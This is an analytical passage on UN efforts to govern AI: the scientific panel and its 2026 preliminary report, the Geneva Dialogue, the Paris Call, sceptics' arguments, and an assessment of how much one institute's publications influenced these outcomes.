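The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026, it appointed all 40 Panel members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The institute had wanted both the United States and China to support the Panel, but only China did. A different design might not have changed that, because the United States objected to the UN being involved in AI governance at all. A council of governments would have offered the United States a seat, but it would also have given other governments more control over the Panel, which developed countries had opposed. The vote doesn't stop American scientists from taking part or American officials from reading the reports, but it makes the United States less likely to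 treat the Panel's findings as common ground with China.

The members come from many fields and include the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. According to *Belgian philosopher*, an interview with him published by UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, several UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

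Bengio also still chairs the report that Britain started, which published its second edition in February 2026. So two tracks exist after all, and they share a chair; Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts as one way to link the tracks. But scientists control both reports, and the proposed track in which governments would work through the evidence together does not exist.

### The preliminary report

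The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. That is very fast by UN standards, though the report is a first survey and the UN expects the full version in 2027.

Its main message is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. The Panel also found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, and warned that the chance to write common rules may not last, as The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports. Other headline findings are:

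- AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a "step change" for governance.
- AI can erode people's shared sense of reality.
- AI is transforming human rights, including those of children.
- AI is useful only where the surrounding conditions support it.

The finding on safeguards is close to what the institute has told diplomats since 2023, and it now comes from a body that the General Assembly appointed. The report also supports the concern about dilution. It covers seven domains, from science and farming to culture and child safety, which leaves less room for the development of advanced AI. A government that wants to know how likely people are to lose control of AI would probably learn more from the specialised report Bengio also chairs.

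The sharpest criticism comes from Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, which objects that the Panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. The Panel itself warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The criticism is fair, but no panel design could have avoided the problem entirely, because companies hold most of the data on their newest models. Pouget and colleagues had proposed that trusted intermediaries collect such data and anonymise it before passing it on to scientists, but the resolution does not include any similar arrangement.

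According to the same critique, the Panel should show where its members disagree. This is closer to what Morse and colleagues recommended than to the rapid consensus the institute hoped for. The Panel writes its own rules, so it can still do this. But governments may decide at the Compact's 2027 review whether to continue its mandate, and by then they will probably have only one full report to judge it by.

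## Whether the UN route works, and what the publications achieved

By late 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing it, but neither could require governments or companies to do anything. AI policy specialists disagree about whether the panel and forum are a useful beginning. There is little independent evidence of how much the institute's publications helped create them.

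### The case against the UN

The fullest version comes from Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay of March 2025. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, was concerned with institutions and treaties that governments would set up before very powerful AI arrives. He thought meaningful ones nearly impossible, for three reasons:

1. The countries that matter most have little to gain. The United States builds most frontier models and can change how companies develop them through its own laws. Checking compliance with a treaty could mean letting outsiders examine confidential models or chip imports, which neither it nor China would readily accept.
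2. Governments disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's example is an American export rule that sorted countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. India landed in the second tier and the line ran through the middle of the EU, yet neither fought the rule as hard as he would expect of governments that thought AI vital to their security.
3. Governments change their minds faster than they can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians took over, reconsidered earlier compromises and almost let the act fail.

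Leicht expects agreements to come in reaction to a crisis instead, and to be narrow, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, raised more practical doubts in October 2025. The UN cannot enforce what its members agree, and it depends on their money, especially that of the United States, which was then reassessing its role in every international organisation. Panel members work unpaid, which could keep out scientists from poorer countries. AEI also doubted that one initiative could both make AI safe and spread its benefits fairly.

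The doubt about money remains well founded, since the Panel has no budget of its own. The doubt about purpose is weaker, because countries with small AI industries would have little reason to join a body concerned only with AI's dangers.

The concentration of computing power adds to the problem. According to Brookings, the Panel's preliminary report put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. If every other country agreed on strict rules and these two stayed out, the rules would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

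Leicht and AEI criticise the UN, or international negotiation in general, and neither discusses the institute. Someone could accept all their arguments and still think the institute's training courses worthwhile.

### What the institute offers in reply

The institute responds to such doubts mostly in practical ways. It presents itself as a neutral party, trains diplomats, and has planned work on US-China relations alongside its work at the UN.

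The plan appears in the 2025 Luma event notice for the San Francisco visit. The institute was "exploring projects" to support mediation between the two powers while it worked on the Panel. It reasoned that governments, especially the American one, have too few diplomats to explain their actions, so rivals and allies misread them. An independent organisation with contacts in many governments could supply some of the missing capacity.

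The same notice makes the claim of neutrality harder to accept. It presents diplomacy and export controls as the two halves of a Western strategy to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". That may have been written to appeal to an American audience, but a Chinese official who read it would have reason to wonder whether the institute sided with the West.

Other organisations already do this kind of work. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tested ideas about the loss of control over AI and built relationships in Shanghai and Beijing before a US-China summit in 2026. In May 2026, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued that the two countries would have to lay the foundation for any global conversation. If he is right, the Simon Institute's US-China work could matter more than its UN work. However, the US-China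 work has the least public evidence behind it, consisting of the plan itself and an event host's remark that the institute had facilitated discussions with China.

The case for the institute's training is stronger, and part of it comes from Leicht. To prepare for a crisis, he wanted governments outside the two great powers, such as Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India, to understand AI before they have to negotiate about it in a hurry. He also wanted experts to have short proposals ready that leaders could adopt piece by piece. The institute's courses serve the first of these aims. According to Digital Watch, they include briefings on compute governance (control over the chips and data centres that AI needs) and on sharing AI's benefits.

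The institute's work only partly fits what Leicht recommended, because he wanted more work inside national governments and the institute mostly trains diplomats posted to Geneva and New York. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in January 2026, he urged safety advocates to turn from global governance to national interests. A month later, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

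Another argument for the UN doesn't depend on restraining the great powers. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, compares AI with international tax. Developing countries are pursuing a tax convention at the UN because they consider the OECD's rules unfair, and they have found such arrangements painful to correct afterwards. With AI, they would like to take part from the start. Fairness is a good reason for the UN to have a role, but the institute's founders were worried about catastrophe, and a fair process could still do little to prevent one.

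### What happened in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

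Even the lower count supports the argument from inclusion. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members belonged to any of the major AI initiatives outside the UN, so roughly 85 or more of the countries that sent delegations to Geneva must have belonged to none of them.

The organisers had also received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that more than half came from Asia and Africa. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments, the institute's main audience, therefore give a lower priority to safety, its chief concern.

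Before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said it should spark AI's "San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He was alluding to the 1945 conference at which governments signed the UN Charter. In Geneva they signed nothing. The co-chairs wrote a summary, and UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

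- AI holds great promise for development, provided countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain far apart in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and closing the gaps will take sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
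- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Loss of control and red lines are missing from all four, although safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's main themes. Aneja and Gupta noticed that participants also said little about AI in war or domestic surveillance, and seldom identified the companies or governments responsible for the harms they discussed. The two fault the Dialogue for attempting too little and want it to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. Leicht doubts that governments would agree to more.

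The most practical idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican suggestion for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, tests in several languages and incident reports that work across borders. In 2023, the institute had asked for compatible incident reports and interoperable standards. This would be a modest gain that governments could achieve without settling who controls AI.

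The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta described the country as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue, which is a little strong but reflects its low level of participation.

The Dialogue's second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and is the last it currently has a mandate to hold. The summaries of both sessions will inform the review of the Compact. Oweke explains that governments could use the review to let the Dialogue negotiate agreements, begin work on a legal instrument, or close both bodies down.

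### Rival groups and the Paris Call

The United States and China spent the same summer building groups of their own. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, gained ten partners in June and reached 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western countries and few African ones joined it, according to participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July.

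Those participants expected little of substance from the General Assembly in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an openly downloadable model causes an incident. They also noted that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to American models. Leicht had predicted this kind of dependence. One speaker thought the UN could still coordinate existing institutions. Chatham House similarly argued that the UN can't bind the United States or China, or compete with their groups, but can help the remaining countries agree on common baselines.

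In November France tried working with a smaller group. On 9 November it published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate".

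This small group went further than the whole UN membership had in the Compact on incident sharing and independent audits, both of which the institute had requested in 2023. It also included some of the companies that build the most advanced models. But the promises have no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that they lacked a means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Working outside the UN made it easier to agree on something specific, but it did not bring in the two countries whose absence matters most.

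Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can produce a text in that time. Governments adopted the Compact less than six months after its zero draft, and took about five months for the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue. In both cases, though, they removed or weakened many of the stronger provisions. Independent oversight would require far more of the leading AI powers than either text did. Guterres also leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to see the talks through.

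On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right that the UN can't restrain the development of advanced AI while the United States and China are unwilling. They have a weaker case against using the UN to inform other governments and make their rules compatible. That work takes fewer resources and needs fewer countries to agree, and it would be useful to have in place if a crisis changed the great powers' minds.

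### The evidence of influence

The best evidence that the institute's work reached officials is that the UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, put its name to two publications when it had a reputation to protect and could have refused. The institute also spoke at a high-level meeting for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, according to Digital Watch's profile. Both are good evidence of access and some trust. They are weaker evidence of demand, since the institute paid for the survey and literature review behind the hazards report, and they don't show whether any government changed a policy after reading either publication.

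The Cambridge review *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) is better understood as part of the same project as the hazards report than as evidence that the report shaped later work. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned the review to introduce the subject and explain how institutions govern such risks. Sundaram and Mani quote the hazards report on why governments need to understand extreme scenarios better. But according to the review's terms of reference, it was meant to inform the preparation of that same report, which had come out two years earlier. Sundaram and Mani also prepared the review in collaboration with the institute, thanked Stauffer for his help, and work at the Cambridge centre that co-published the hazards report.

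Citations from people with no such ties would be stronger evidence. But a low count wouldn't be conclusive, because much of the writing on these risks appears outside academic journals and, as Sundaram and Mani point out, standard database searches miss it. Diplomats also rarely cite the briefings they use.

The UN's website hosts the Simon Institute's submission, but this shows only that the institute took part in the consultation, as hundreds of others did. One outside reader, Schmidt, called the institute's later response to the zero draft "excellent". He had spent a couple of hours trying to understand the UN's role in AI, and he was writing for effective altruists, the community the institute came from. His praise suggests that the response was clear and useful to a newcomer, but it isn't evidence of what negotiators thought.

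There are few independent reviews of the institute. Sempere (2021) wrote one that June, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, and described it as "brief and cursory". He argued that a few new organisations probably achieve most of the good, so donors should fund many, wait about two years and then drop most of them. He therefore thought two years of funding for the institute seemed valuable, though he was "not very certain". The same argument would apply to almost any new organisation. The institute was only months old at the time, had little to evaluate, and would not concentrate on AI for another two years.

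Donors kept funding the institute well beyond that trial period. This is some evidence that its work was effective, since they had probably seen private reports, although they were already convinced that advanced AI is dangerous.

Claims by the institute and its hosts are the weakest evidence. The Luma notice, an invitation to an event with the institute's staff, calls the institute "well-respected among international organizations and diplomats" for its work on processes like the Compact. That may well be true, but the notice doesn't name any diplomat who holds this view.

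### Why a matching text proves little

The Compact calls for interoperable standards, as the institute recommended, but many others wanted the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed. Organisations that follow a negotiation closely also tend to recommend things that governments are already inclined to accept.

A match is stronger evidence of the institute's influence when the request is distinctive, because the phrase was less likely to end up in the text without the institute's help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a phrase was certain to appear if the institute had real influence, and had a 90% chance of appearing without its help. Finding the phrase would then multiply the odds of influence by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If the chance without the institute's help were 10%, finding the phrase would multiply the odds by ten.

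The institute made several unusual requests, such as the one for citizens' assemblies, and the Compact includes none of them. This is some evidence that the institute had little effect on the wording, but it is far from conclusive. Unusual requests are the hardest to get adopted, and good advice may lead a delegation to drop a bad proposal, which would leave no trace in the final text.

Three kinds of evidence would be more persuasive:

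- A drafting history in which unusual wording appears first in the institute's comments, then in a delegation's proposal and then in the next revision.
- Accounts from negotiators with no ties to the institute, explaining what they changed after reading its work or attending a briefing.
- A comparison between missions that took a course and similar missions still waiting for a place, using a test of what their diplomats know or the statements they make.

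The appearance of "existential risk" in *Our Common Agenda* is much better evidence of influence than a shared preference for interoperable standards. The phrase is unusual, and it had a known route into the report through personal contacts in Guterres's office.

The institute would find it hard to publish this kind of evidence about itself, because some of its advice is private and a diplomat may not want it known that a think tank helped with a national position. An outside evaluator could interview negotiators in confidence and publish only the overall findings. The Compact's review would be a good time for this, since the evaluator could still ask many of the people who negotiated the Panel and the Dialogue what they remember.
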